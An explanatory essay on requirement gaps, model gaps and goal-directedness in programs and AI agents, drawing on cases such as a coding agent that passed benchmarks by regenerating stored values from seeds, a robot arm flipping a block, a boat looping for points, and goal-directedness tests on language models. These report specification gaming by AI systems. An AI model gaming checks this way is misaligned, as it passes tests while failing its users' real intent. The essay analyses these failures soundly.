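# Why computer programs miss their makers' goals: incomplete specifications and narrow representations of the world

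## What a program is told, what it can see and what people want

A computer program works from the instructions its makers wrote and the data it receives while running. The makers usually care about something outside both, such as whether a payroll pays the right people or a parcel arrives undamaged. They specify only part of what they want and give the program only a few measurements of the world. The program can therefore follow every instruction and calculate correctly, yet still produce a result that the people responsible for it reject.

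*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) assigns a letter to each part of this problem. Its running example is a key-value store, about the simplest kind of database, in which a client stores a value under a key and later uses that key to retrieve it.

| Part | Letter | What it is | In the key-value store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | I | What the people responsible want to happen in the world, whether or not anyone has written it down | Clients get back whatever they put in, and quickly |
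| Written objective | R | The recorded statement of what the system must achieve | Rules for reading and writing, plus "maximise throughput" |
| Real world | W | Everything that can affect the system once it is in use | Real clients, sending whatever data they like |
| World model | M | The conditions in the world that the program or its testers represent or assume | A type of machine, a memory limit, artificial test traffic |
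| Implementation | P | The code and its configuration | The store itself |
| Evaluator | E | The procedure for accepting or rejecting P | Correctness tests and a speed measurement |

Krentsel and colleagues call R the requirements and M the environment model, which is unrelated to language models. M may not exist as a document, and often consists of the assumptions built into the tests. Intent has no authoritative written form, because any part of it that someone writes down becomes part of R.

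Development is then a loop. A developer or an AI coding agent keeps revising P until

E(P, R, M) = pass

while R, M and E stay fixed. A pass shows, at best, that P satisfies R under the conditions in M. The people who will depend on the program need to know something else, namely that P satisfies I in W. Two differences separate these claims. The *requirement gap* is the difference between I and R, between what people want and what they wrote. The *model gap* is the difference between W and M, between the world and the conditions that the program or its testers assumed.

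Requirement gaps can come from requirements that are incomplete, ambiguous, conflicting or out of date. "Put and get values" leaves out whether a value must survive a crash. A networking team and a billing team may interpret "Prioritize VIP traffic" differently. A strict limit on delay may conflict with a rule to encrypt every request, with no rule for which takes priority. A requirement that was right last year may become wrong when the law or the product changes. Model gaps come from assumptions about the conditions in which a program will run, or about how the tests observe it. A proof that data survive a crash may wrongly assume how the disk saves data. A test may replace an outside service with a stand-in that lacks the real service's limits on the number of requests.

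A running program's *representation* is the set of variables, data types and sensor readings in which it records the world. The testers' assumptions can include much more than this. For example, a tester may know that a delivery drone flies over people, even if the drone's software has no variable for recording them.

### The store that regenerated its data

The key-value store comes from Jitskit, a pipeline that Liu, Krentsel and colleagues built and describe in *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (2026). In Jitskit, AI coding agents write an entire store from scratch to suit one machine and one pattern of traffic. Engineers describe the required properties, the hardware and the expected workload on three separate cards. The agents write a store, the pipeline tests it and measures its speed, and the next round starts from the results.

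On one workload from YCSB, a common benchmark for such databases, about twelve rounds passed with no progress. Then Jitskit reported that throughput had risen about sixfold. A human reviewer, surprised by the gain, read the code and found a pseudo-random number generator in the part that handles reads. The benchmark uses synthetic data, computing each value by a fixed formula from the key and a small seed. The agent's program kept only a 16-byte seed for each key and ran the formula again whenever a client asked for the value. The results matched what the benchmark had written, so the program passed its correctness checks. It was also very fast, because the seeds for the entire workload fitted in memory. (The YCSB-style values in the paper's main experiments are 100 bytes long.) The store would have been useless for real customer data, such as addresses and order histories, because no formula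 can generate it.

Krentsel and colleagues attribute this failure to both gaps. There was a requirement gap because nobody had written that the store must keep the values its clients supply. Few people would think to write this, and the researchers say they didn't either. There was also a model gap because the benchmark sent predictable values, while real clients send arbitrary ones.

Closing one of these gaps would leave the other open. If engineers switch to unpredictable test values, M moves closer to W, but R still has no line about keeping clients' data. If they add that line but don't change the benchmark, R moves closer to I, but the test traffic still differs from real traffic as much as before.

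Unpredictable values would have been the more useful of the two repairs here, because the formula would return the wrong bytes and the program would fail at the first read. With only the extra line in R, the program violates its written objective but still passes any test that only compares output bytes, because its output is right. Somebody would also have to write a test that checks what the store has kept. Liu and colleagues recommend combining hidden randomness in the values with tests of what the store has kept, such as recovery after a restart.

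One can also doubt that R was at fault. The example card that Liu and colleagues print says a read must return the "last Upsert", meaning the last write that added or replaced a value. If the early runs used that wording, and if the rule covers any value a client might send, then it already implies storage, because a program cannot return arbitrary data it has not kept. Their catalogue of such tricks lists this one under "workload overfit", not "specification mismatch". The model gap is therefore hard to dispute, but whether there was also a requirement gap depends on how generously one reads a rule a few words long.

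The same project has clearer examples of each. In one, an engineer asked for a store with an 8-gigabyte memory budget. The first workable program took up 8.0 gigabytes while idle and ran out of memory within thirty seconds of the test. The test conditions were realistic enough to expose the problem, so the failure came from a requirement gap and not from the model. The card didn't say to leave room for everything else that needs memory, because its human author had assumed any sensible engineer would do so. Once the card had a field for headroom, the same agent left about 15 per cent free.

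The run on a recording of traffic from Meta's caches shows a model gap. The agent's program skipped the hash function, which turns an arbitrary key into a place in memory, and used the key itself as the address. The program ran 17 per cent faster. This worked because the test software had turned the keys into a dense run of whole numbers. With text keys or widely scattered numbers, different keys would land in the same place and the store would silently return wrong data. Only the assumption about keys needed rewriting, not the rules about reads. Liu and colleagues add that if the keys in the intended deployment really are dense whole numbers, engineers should write that on the workload card, and the shortcut then becomes a legitimate optimisation. The code would be the same in both cases, so nobody could tell from the code alone whether it was faulty.

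### Gaps and bugs

An ordinary bug is simpler. The program violates its written objective in a situation its makers had provided for (P breaks R under M). We can explain the bug without referring to the intent or the outside world.

Jitskit produced one of these too. A torn read is a read that catches a value half overwritten, and the requirement card for the experiments forbade it. One version of the store allowed torn reads when a new value was exactly as long as the old one. This happened 3 times in 675 million reads. Ten passes of automated code review missed the fault, and a very long test run caught it. Liu and colleagues list it among violations of rules that nobody had written down, but their card rules out torn reads, so it is better described as a bug. Had the tests been shorter, the program would probably have passed, and there would also have been what Krentsel and colleagues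 call an *evaluation gap*, in which E accepts P although P violates R in some situation that M includes.

In principle, engineers can close an evaluation gap for a fixed R and M with a sound mathematical proof that P satisfies R in every situation M allows. The proof does not change the requirement gap or the model gap, and Krentsel and colleagues argue that in an open and changing world nobody can generally certify that those two gaps are closed.

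The diagnosis matters because the repairs differ. For a bug, engineers correct P and add a test to keep it from returning. For a requirement gap, they must first rewrite R. For a model gap, they must revise M or the tests and monitoring based on it. If they only patch the code after a gap causes damage, the next program an agent writes for the same cards can fail in the same way.

Older engineering practice makes a similar distinction. NASA's *Distinctions between Product Verification and Product Validation* defines verification as showing that a product complies with each "shall" statement in its requirements, and validation as showing that it "accomplishes the intended purpose in the intended environment". The intended purpose is I and the intended environment is part of W, so either gap can cause a product to pass verification but fail validation.

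AI safety researchers have tended to use one word, "specification", for most of this. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, distinguish three levels of it with the example of a robot that has to move a mug. The ideal specification is what the designer wants: the mug in its new place, in reasonable time, with nothing broken. The design specification is the formula the designer supplies, perhaps one that encourages keeping a distance from other objects and penalises slowness or wrong placement. The revealed specification is what the robot does. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, define misspecification as the gap between the ideal and design specifications. They count the training environment as part of the design specification, alongside the reward. A robot whose formula omits breakage and a robot trained in a simulator where mugs never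 break would therefore both count as misspecified. In the notation of Krentsel and colleagues, the missing penalty is a requirement gap and the unbreakable mugs are a model gap, which rewriting the formula would not fix.

### A spreadsheet and a drone

Two systems more familiar than a key-value store show how little of the world a program may represent.

A spreadsheet works only with the contents of its cells. OASIS's *Open Document Format for Office Applications (OpenDocument) Version 1.2*, a published standard for office files, has value types for text, numbers, dates, percentages, currency amounts and logical values. A currency cell containing 40,000 may record a signed contract or a salesman's guess. The formula that totals the column treats the two alike, and its arithmetic is correct in both cases.

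A drone's flight controller has sensor data, but its view of the world is also narrow. In PX4, open-source autopilot software, a navigation filter combines sensor readings to estimate the aircraft's orientation, velocity and position, the errors of its motion sensors, the surrounding magnetic field, the wind and the height of the terrain. A controller compares the estimated state with a setpoint, such as a desired position, and outputs a correction. The filter does not estimate whether a child is standing where the drone is about to land. Other software on board may look for obstacles, but the position controller uses only its setpoint and the estimate. If the position estimate is off by ten metres, the controller brings the estimate to the setpoint, and the aircraft stops ten metres from where its operator wanted it.

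### Whether a program can misread a goal

People often say that the machine misread its goal in failures like these, which does little harm as shorthand. The PX4 documentation also describes the controller's "goal" as making a measured value match the setpoint. But a control loop that subtracts one number from another doesn't read anything, so it can't literally misread a goal.

The phrase is harder to dismiss when it is applied to AI agents. Kenton and colleagues thought it unclear whether the systems of 2021 had intent at all. They wrote that asking a system what it was trying to do would not settle the matter, since nobody would know whether to trust the answer. They also describe a way around the question, taken from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. An analyst may treat a system as an agent with an objective so long as this predicts its behaviour well, whether or not anything inside the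 system corresponds to that objective.

Some behaviour of current agents does look like misreading in the everyday sense. An agent may act as though R contained a rule that nobody wrote or wanted, for instance by silently dropping duplicate refund requests. Krentsel and colleagues classify this as hallucination, because the recorded requirements stay the same while the agent works from a made-up version of them. In the key-value store case, by contrast, the agent produced a program that satisfied the checks and raised the score without inventing a rule. The checks did not match what the researchers had wanted, so "misread" describes that failure poorly even if we grant that an agent can read.

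Writers offer five explanations for why programs miss their makers' goals. Some hold that the machine has no goals, and that the only goals involved belong to the people who build and use it. Others blame the written objective, which leaves out things its authors cared about. Others say the program represents too little of the world, so that even a perfect objective would refer to things it cannot register. Researchers who study learning systems add that training can instil a goal nobody wrote, sometimes even when all the feedback was correct. Still others think programs fail because they don't understand people, and expect a system with that understanding to do what its makers mean.

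More than one of these views can apply to the same accident, but they disagree about whether to look for the fault in the objective or in the representation. They therefore lead to different remedies, with better sensors and wider data types for a program that could not register what mattered, and a better understanding of what people want for one that registered the facts but acted wrongly on them. They also differ on whether anyone can rule out such failures before a program is used, or can only limit the damage and correct the program afterwards.

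## The view that a program has no goal to misread

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander made the best-known case for the first explanation, that only people have goals, in his thought experiment *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011).

### The robot and the lens

Alexander's robot carries a camera and a laser on a turret. Its whole program is a short loop:

1. Move forward a set distance.
2. Sweep the camera, averaging the red, green and blue values of the pixels.
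3. If the blue value passes a threshold, stop and fire the laser at the part of the world that matches the blue area of the image.
4. Carry on.

Anyone watching the robot would say that it destroys blue objects. They might guess that surgeons use it to burn away cancer cells marked with blue dye, or that a security agency built it to fight terrorists in blue uniforms. Either way, they would explain its behaviour by the goal of reducing the amount of blue in the world.

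Alexander then adds a grey projector that casts a hologram of a blue object. Every time the robot enters the room, it ignores the projector and fires through the hologram, with no effect. A machine trying to reduce blue would destroy the projector. Next, someone fits a colour-inverting lens over the camera, so that blue things register as yellow and yellow things as blue. The robot now ignores blue objects and burns yellow ones.

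The robot does nothing to stop the person with the lens. To resist, a program would have to predict that the lens will change what the laser hits, treat that change as a loss, and have a way to prevent it. The loop makes no predictions and keeps no count of blue objects. The robot also doesn't adjust afterwards by firing at whatever registers as yellow. Adjusting would require an error signal, such as a comparison between the objects destroyed and the objects its makers wanted destroyed. The loop only compares a pixel value with a threshold, and the lens doesn't change how that comparison works.

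Alexander also rules out ignorance as the cause. He gives the robot a side module with human-level intelligence, which understands holograms and can work out that the laser is hitting yellow objects. The robot behaves as before, because no line of the program connects the module's conclusions to the laser.

One could still say the robot has a goal by rewording that goal, for example as minimising whatever its current visual system represents as blue, except for holograms. Alexander compares this to overfitting a curve, which means adding terms to a formula until it passes through every known point but no longer predicts the next one. He concludes that the robot is a "behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". A utility-maximiser picks the action it expects to lead to the highest-scoring outcome. If the Department of Homeland Security built the robot, the goal of destroying blue things was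 the department's.

The label "blue-minimiser" is doubtful even in an ordinary room, because white light has a strong blue component and the rule as written would also make the robot fire at a white wall. Alexander doesn't mention this, but it supports his argument.

The thought experiment is less decisive about programs in general. In a comment under the post, Wei Dai described a robot that behaves the same way but plans its actions. It models the world as a flat grid of coloured cells, predicts that any blue cell it shoots will change colour, and scores blue cells negatively. This robot would also fire through the hologram, so failing Alexander's tests doesn't prove that a program has no goal. The goal may refer to a crude model of the world. Another commenter added that such a robot could score just as well by altering its camera to register less blue.

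### Names and moves

In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott made a related complaint about the names programmers choose, calling labels such as "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL" wishful mnemonics. He wrote that a researcher who names a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" is "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question", and may mislead himself most of all. McDermott suggested that the researcher call the loop "G0034" instead and see whether he can still convince anyone that it implements some part of understanding. Mitchell (2021) quotes the passage in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*. According to a summary by Jocelyn Ireson-Paine, McDermott admitted to making the mistakes he ridiculed.

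If a programmer had called Alexander's loop "MINIMISE_BLUE", the lens would seem to make it malfunction. Under the name G0034, the loop just compares a number with a threshold, and nobody would expect it to cope with a lens. McDermott's phrase "until proven innocent" puts the burden of proof on the programmer, but it allows that a programmer might meet that burden by showing that a program does have a goal.

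Mitchell finds the same habit decades later, for example when DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis said that the goal of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, was to beat the best human players. She grants that experts may mean such wording as shorthand, but thinks it can still influence how they judge their own systems.

A third argument would hold even if programs did have goals. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro warned that a goal-seeking system, even one that only plays chess, might try to acquire computing power or remove people in its way. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a post from a research project at Utrecht University, replies that programmers define the search space, the set of positions and moves that the algorithm looks through. Winning is defined only within that space. Extra computing power lets the program look further ahead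 in the same game, but the program can never select "take over another computer" because that is not on its list of moves.

This is correct for an ordinary chess program, but it is less reassuring as the set of moves grows. Even according to the post, someone who teaches chess to a military drone that can identify and kill combatants shouldn't be surprised when it kills its opponent. The coding agent that built the key-value store also had a very large set of moves. It could write any program, including one that kept none of its clients' data, which nobody had thought of as an option.

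### Goals as predictions

Dennett's *intentional stance* is the standard reply to the claim that goals exist only in the observer's description. On this approach, we judge the description by how well it predicts behavior. For example, we can predict a chess program's next move far more easily by assuming it is trying to win than by tracing its code.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this idea into a number. They start with a candidate goal and work out how a system pursuing it would behave at each level of competence, assuming that its choices are otherwise as random as possible. They pick the level that best fits the observed behaviour and calculate how much better it predicts each action than a blind guess would:

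goal-directedness = average of [log p − log(1/n)]

Here p is the probability the best-fitting model gave to the action the system took, and n is the number of actions available. For a sequence of decisions, the measure adds up the terms. In their example, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards it scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options, and one that moves at random scores 0.

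Alexander and Dennett disagree less than they seem to. Someone using Dennett's intentional stance would call the robot a blue-minimiser in ordinary rooms, where the description works, and drop the description once the lens is on. Alexander would say the description was mistaken from the start. If they had read the code, both would predict the same behaviour with the lens on.

One weakness of the stance is that several goals may predict the same behaviour, a problem that matters more for complicated systems. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask whether the mouse is after this piece of cheese, any cheese or relief from hunger. They conclude that measures of goal-directedness describe how well a model fits a system, and that goal-directedness is not an objective property that can be measured. They accept that the measures can still be useful.

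The problem is worse with language models. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that we can usually assume an animal has drives such as feeding and fleeing, and then infer its beliefs from its actions. With a language model, we are unsure of both the drives and the beliefs. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) found no strong evidence that these systems have the intentionality people attribute to them. This finding doesn't contradict Dennett's position, which requires only that the attribution predict behavior well.

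### When blue and cancer come apart

Some AI safety researchers have objected that Alexander's robot is too simple. If its makers had trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it each time it destroyed a blue object, it would look like a machine designed to minimise blue, though not designed very well. These researchers ask what such a robot should do when features that used to occur together no longer do, a problem they call *model splintering*.

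In the surgical version, blue dye marks cancer cells in nearly all the training cases. The goals "destroy blue cells" and "destroy cancer cells" required the same shots in training, so the reward the robot received fits both. They require different shots for a later patient, who may have healthy cells that absorbed the dye, cancer cells that did not, and loose dye between them.

The proposed remedy is to have the robot detect that several goals fit its reward, hold back where those goals conflict and ask its makers which one they meant. Later it would also have to allow for mistakes and biases in their answers. Reinforcement learning would not produce this behaviour by itself, so designers would have to build it in. They would need a way to show a surgeon the statistical patterns the robot had learned, and a rule for when to ask. A more cautious rule would miss fewer of the cases that matter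 but would interrupt the operation more often.

Accepting the remedy means accepting much of Alexander's point. If the robot has to ask people what it should shoot at, its features and its reward did not determine the answer, and the goal that counts is still the people's.

### Blocking the usual route

The dispute has practical consequences when something blocks a system's usual way of producing an outcome. A system that runs a fixed routine will repeat the same actions and fail, while one that selects actions for their results will change its actions, provided it can detect the obstacle and has another way to produce the outcome. Engineers can stop Alexander's robot just by taping over its camera, but with the second kind of system they would have to consider what else it could do.

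*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this difference to define an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world in a different way. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price, whereas a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider. Watching a system in its normal surroundings therefore isn't enough to show that it is an agent, since a perfect fit there may be an accident.

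By this definition, a thermostat alone is not an agent. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still turns the heater on when the room is cold. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with its design process does count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, since the training process adapts but the finished program usually doesn't. The definition therefore implies that the goal of Alexander's original robot belongs to its makers, as he says.

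The definition also gives a prediction for the trained version of the robot. If its makers fit the lens during training and go on rewarding it for destroying objects that really are blue, it should learn to fire at what registers as yellow. If they fit the lens after training has ended, it should go on burning yellow objects like the original. (Training can also leave a system competently pursuing a goal that nobody intended, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation.)

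*Artificial Id* (2026) describes controllers that did adapt to a change much like the lens. The experimenters gave them no task objective, but the controllers varied by mutation, and some persisted longer than others. When the experimenters changed what a signal in the environment meant, the controllers replaced their learned response while still running. The thermostat question arises here too, because the adaptation may have come from mutation and selection rather than from any single controller.

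### Tests on language models

A language model's weights normally stay fixed while it is in use, but the model can react to its input, so it may change its behavior without retraining. Researchers have begun to measure how reliably it does so.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, wanted to separate a lack of ability from a failure to use it. Their score is

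GD = (actual − random) / (full use − random)

where each term is an average result on the task: what the model achieved, what random actions would achieve, and what the model would achieve if it used all the abilities it had shown in separate tests. If random choices gave towers of 15 centimetres, full use of its abilities gave 18 and the model's own towers averaged 17, it would score two-thirds. A weak model can score 1 by doing as well as it is able to.

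The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in a simulated world of three to five blocks, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a measuring tool with random errors of about 10 per cent and no limit on the number of measurements. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but then measured each only once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little.

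Two of the tests come close to blocking a route. In one, the environment replaced a fifth of the model's actions with random ones and sometimes inserted irrelevant Wikipedia passages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash still scored very high. In the other, a tower of 15 blocks collapsed partway through, and the model could rebuild it or give up. Ranking the models by willingness to rebuild gave roughly the same order as the main score, except among the Gemini models. A fixed routine like Alexander's would not repair a tower, so it is useful, though imperfect, to describe these models as having a goal. The scores don't apply to present-day agents, because the models date from early 2025 and the researchers left out reasoning models. Those models often invented the environment's responses.

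Newer systems still do not always persist at a task. *Push Your Agent* (2026) measured whether agents keep working until an outside check confirms that they have completed a stated amount of work. Even the stronger agents had difficulty when the amount was large.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for signs of a goal in one model's behaviour and internal activity. The model, GPT-OSS-20B, had to move through small mazes to a marked square. Rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference to its performance. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the square in all 100 runs. A program that only moved towards the square would have got stuck at the door.

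The researchers then removed the door but left the now useless key. The model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wasted moves went towards it. In mazes with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the model collected the key 67 per cent of the time. It reached the square 71 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent in the same mazes without a key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress from text about games. If so, the same model adapts its route to reach an outcome and also follows a habit that doesn't help it do so, which fits neither Alexander's description nor that of a pure utility-maximiser.

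They also trained a small network to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity, and it identified around 70 per cent of the squares correctly. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right in the reconstructed one. At best, this suggests that many errors came from an inaccurate internal representation of the maze rather than the lack of a goal. With only four possible moves, some of the matches would occur by chance, and the real maze predicted the model's moves better overall than the reconstruction did (about 87 against 82.5 per cent). The researchers changed the model's choices only when they altered its internal activity in every layer at once, so they have not shown that the model uses the maze they decoded to choose its moves.

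A model's statements about what it prefers are also a poor guide to its goals. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) gave seven models pairs of writing and translation tasks that differed only in the promised consequence of success, such as how many lives it would save in a given country. Judges compared the two results without seeing the promised consequences. If the preferences worked as goals, the models should have done better work for the outcomes they ranked higher, but the study found a gap between their preferences and their behaviour.

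## The view that the written objective leaves things out

A program with no goal of its own can still cause trouble by following an incomplete objective. George Dantzig (1990) described in *The Diet Problem* how this happened when he asked a computer to plan his meals.

### A computer plans a diet

Dantzig, a mathematician, had invented the simplex method for linear programming. Linear programming finds the amounts that make one weighted total as large or as small as possible while keeping other weighted totals within limits. One early test of the method, in 1947, was to find the cheapest diet that met a person's nutritional needs, given 77 foods and nine requirements. Nine clerks with desk calculators took about 120 person-days to find the answer, a diet costing $39.69 a year in 1939 prices.

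In the early 1950s, after his doctor advised him to lose weight, he set up a new version on an IBM 701 computer at the RAND Corporation, with data on more than 500 foods and a limit of 1,500 calories a day. He disliked being hungry and had no interest in saving money, so he replaced cost with a measure of how full the food would make him feel. Unlike prices, figures for fullness aren't published, so he used the weight of the food minus the weight of the water in it.

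The first menu was plausible except that it included 500 gallons of vinegar. The data source listed vinegar as a weak acid with no water in it, so the program counted its entire weight as filling. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next menu called for 200 bouillon cubes a day. He tried four in a cup of hot water and had to spit out the brine. When he asked his doctor why the nutritional requirements set no limit on salt, the doctor replied that most people had enough sense not to eat too much. He then limited the cubes to three a day. The program next selected two pounds of bran and, once he had limited the bran, two pounds of blackstrap molasses. His wife, Anne, then put him on a diet of her own, using some ideas from the menus, and he lost 22 pounds.

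The vinegar and the bouillon look like the same mistake, but they need different repairs. Vinegar is mostly water, so with a correct entry the same formula would have given it almost no credit. The error was in the data, which makes it a model gap. (Five hundred gallons would also fit under the calorie limit only if the data gave vinegar practically no calories, so either a second entry was wrong or the amount grew in the telling.)

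Better data would not have removed the bouillon. The cubes are dry, so the formula correctly counted nearly all their weight. The program lacked a limit on salt. Such limits are part of the written objective if "objective" means everything the program has to achieve or respect. Mathematicians use "objective function" more narrowly, for the formula to be maximised. Dantzig kept that formula throughout and fixed the program by adding a constraint. He says this is how upper bounds on variables began in linear programming.

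His limit on cubes did not cover other salty foods, such as anchovies and soy sauce, as a limit on salt would have. His limit on bran likewise did not address whatever makes eating two pounds of it a day a bad idea, and the program switched to another food with similar nutrients.

### Bottles and clicks

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, gave an early general warning about objectives that leave things out in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He imagined a machine that learns to fight a push-button war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what a country wants, he wrote, the machine may win "a nominal victory on points" and sacrifice everything the country cares about, even its survival. His more ordinary example is a bottle factory programmed to maximize productivity, an objective that leaves out how many bottles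 people will buy. The factory could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

Stuart Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, extends the warning to most of AI. In what he calls the standard model, people supply a fixed objective and the machine finds the best way to achieve it. Control theory, operations research, statistics and economics work similarly. This is fine on a simulated chessboard, but he argues that in the real world it is "seldom possible to specify objectives completely and correctly".

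Russell's main example is the software that chooses what people see on social media, typically to maximise clicks. It can get more clicks by showing people what they like, or by changing people so that their clicks are easier to predict. Citing a magazine article, Russell states as fact that the software changes people, but he says only that this may be contributing to polarisation.

These warnings leave open what happens to the things an objective omits. A stronger claim is that a program optimising the objective will tend to push those things to extremes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a version of this claim in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* and set out the assumptions it needs.

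### What the theorems assume

Their model describes the world as a list of amounts, one for each thing a person cares about:

- There are L amounts, s = (s₁, …, s_L), and each has a minimum, b₁ to b_L.
- The true value U(s) rises whenever any of the amounts rises.
- Resources are limited. A state is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, and C also rises with every amount, so having more of anything uses up some of what is available.
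- The machine's score depends on only some of the amounts, fewer than L, and rises with each of those.
- The machine keeps improving its score until it approaches the highest score that any possible state allows.

U, C and the score must also be continuous, meaning that they do not jump.

The first theorem is that if the machine settles on a final state, every omitted amount is at its minimum. To prove this, suppose an omitted amount were still above its minimum. The machine could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an amount that counts toward the score. The score would rise, so the state would not be final.

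This doesn't yet show that the result is bad, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that it may not even be suboptimal. Their second theorem is about when the loss has no limit. It applies if, for every level of true value u, however low, the set of possible states worth at least u is bounded. This means that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worth less than u. Maximising any incomplete score then eventually brings the true value down to u or below, provided that the minimum of an omitted amount is low enough. Conversely, if the set is unbounded for some u, there is an incomplete score, and a way of maximising it, that does not have this result.

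To illustrate the first theorem, suppose 90 units are shared among three goods and the true value is the sum of the square roots of the three amounts, so each extra unit of a good is worth less than the one before. The score adds up the first two square roots and leaves out the third.

| Units of each good | Score (first two goods) | True value (all three) |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 70 | 6.3 | 14.7 |
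| 30, 30, 30 | 11.0 | 16.4 |
| 40, 40, 10 | 12.6 | 15.8 |
| 44, 44, 2 | 13.3 | 14.7 |
| 45, 45, 0 | 13.4 | 13.4 |

The score rises with each row of the table. The true value rises until the goods are equal and then falls, but it stays above its starting level until the third good is down to about two units. A machine that stopped before that point would have raised the true value despite its incomplete objective.

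The loss here is limited because the amount of the third good can't fall below zero. The second theorem requires a good whose amount can keep falling below zero, like a bank balance, with each unit lost reducing the true value by more than the last. The machine would then keep reducing the third good to increase the other two, and the true value would fall without limit.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their second theorem with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The system's score includes only revenue and engagement, and as the system raises it, the true value rises at first and then falls. But the example doesn't quite meet the theorem's assumptions. A negative amount has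 a positive square, so it uses up resources too, and the system gains nothing by going below zero. If revenue and engagement count equally, the system ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the others. The true value is then about 14.1, compared with a best possible value of 20, so the loss is bounded.

### Blocks, boats and idle experts

By 2020 AI researchers had collected about 60 cases in which a system met the literal terms of its objective without producing the intended outcome. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses its title phrase for this behaviour and reviews several of the cases.

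In one example, a robot arm had to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. The researchers rewarded the arm for the height of the red block's bottom face when the arm was not touching the block. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised the bottom face without stacking the blocks. Krakovna and colleagues say a fuller description would have required the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block.

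In another example, a program steered a boat in the computer game *Coast Runners*. Its designers wanted it to finish the race quickly, but they also gave it points for hitting green blocks along the course, to help it learn. It went round in circles, hitting the same blocks again and again. Researchers call such intermediate points reward shaping. The points for the green blocks lacked a known form that avoids this problem, in which each position has a fixed value, like a height on a map, and a move earns the value of its end position minus the value of its starting position. A loop then earns nothing overall (leaving aside any discounting of later points).

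Some cases have a different cause. A simulated robot learning to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Krakovna and colleagues trace this to incorrect assumptions about the simulator's physics, which makes it a model gap, although they use "misspecification" broadly enough to include it. Adding "stay upright" to the reward might have stopped this particular behavior, but the simulation would still have been wrong about what legs can do.

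In a more recent case, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let the Barbarians In*, used language models to write and improve algorithms for ten problems in computer systems. One problem was balancing the load in a mixture-of-experts model. This type of language model is divided into many sub-networks, called experts, and only a few of them process any given piece of text. Because some experts are used more than others, the algorithm has to decide how many copies of each to make and which processors should hold them, so that no processor has far more work than the rest.

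Half the score was for speed, meaning how quickly the algorithm could rearrange the experts. The other half was for balance, calculated as

balance = average load per processor / highest load on any processor

A balance of 1 means every processor has the same load. One generated program achieved a high balance by giving 97 per cent of the experts a weight of zero. This worked because the balance formula compares the loads on the processors and doesn't count how many experts receive any work. The researchers then required at least one copy of every expert.

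Krentsel and colleagues classify this as only a requirement gap, whereas the key-value store also had a model gap because its benchmark sent unrealistic data. The diagnosis is convincing because more realistic traffic would not have closed the loophole in the formula.

### When an omission does no harm

We can't tell from these cases how often an omission matters. They all became known because something went wrong, and nobody collects examples of incomplete objectives that worked well. Nearly every objective omits something. The formula for the cheapest diet left out taste, and most people who instruct a builder don't mention the neighbours' pets.

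Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that incompleteness alone does not make an objective unsafe. A score that is always twice the true value plus seven is wrong for nearly every option, but it ranks them all correctly, so the top-scoring option is still the best one. They consider an objective defective when at least one of the top-scoring options is unacceptable to the people responsible. Even then, the system may not fail, since a permission check or another safeguard may prevent it from choosing that option or carrying it out.

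In the example of the three goods, the omission would be harmless if the true value were the plain sum of the units instead of the sum of their square roots. The machine would still reduce the third good to zero, as the first theorem requires, but every way of sharing out the 90 units would be worth 90, so nobody would be worse off. Reducing an omitted good to its minimum therefore does damage only if people value the last units of that good more than the extra units of the others.

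Sienicki and Sienicki also limit how much value can be lost by choosing the option with the best score. If the score and the true value, on a common scale, differ by at most ε for every available option, then the chosen option's true value is at most 2ε below the best available. At worst, the score overrates the chosen option by ε and underrates the best one by ε.

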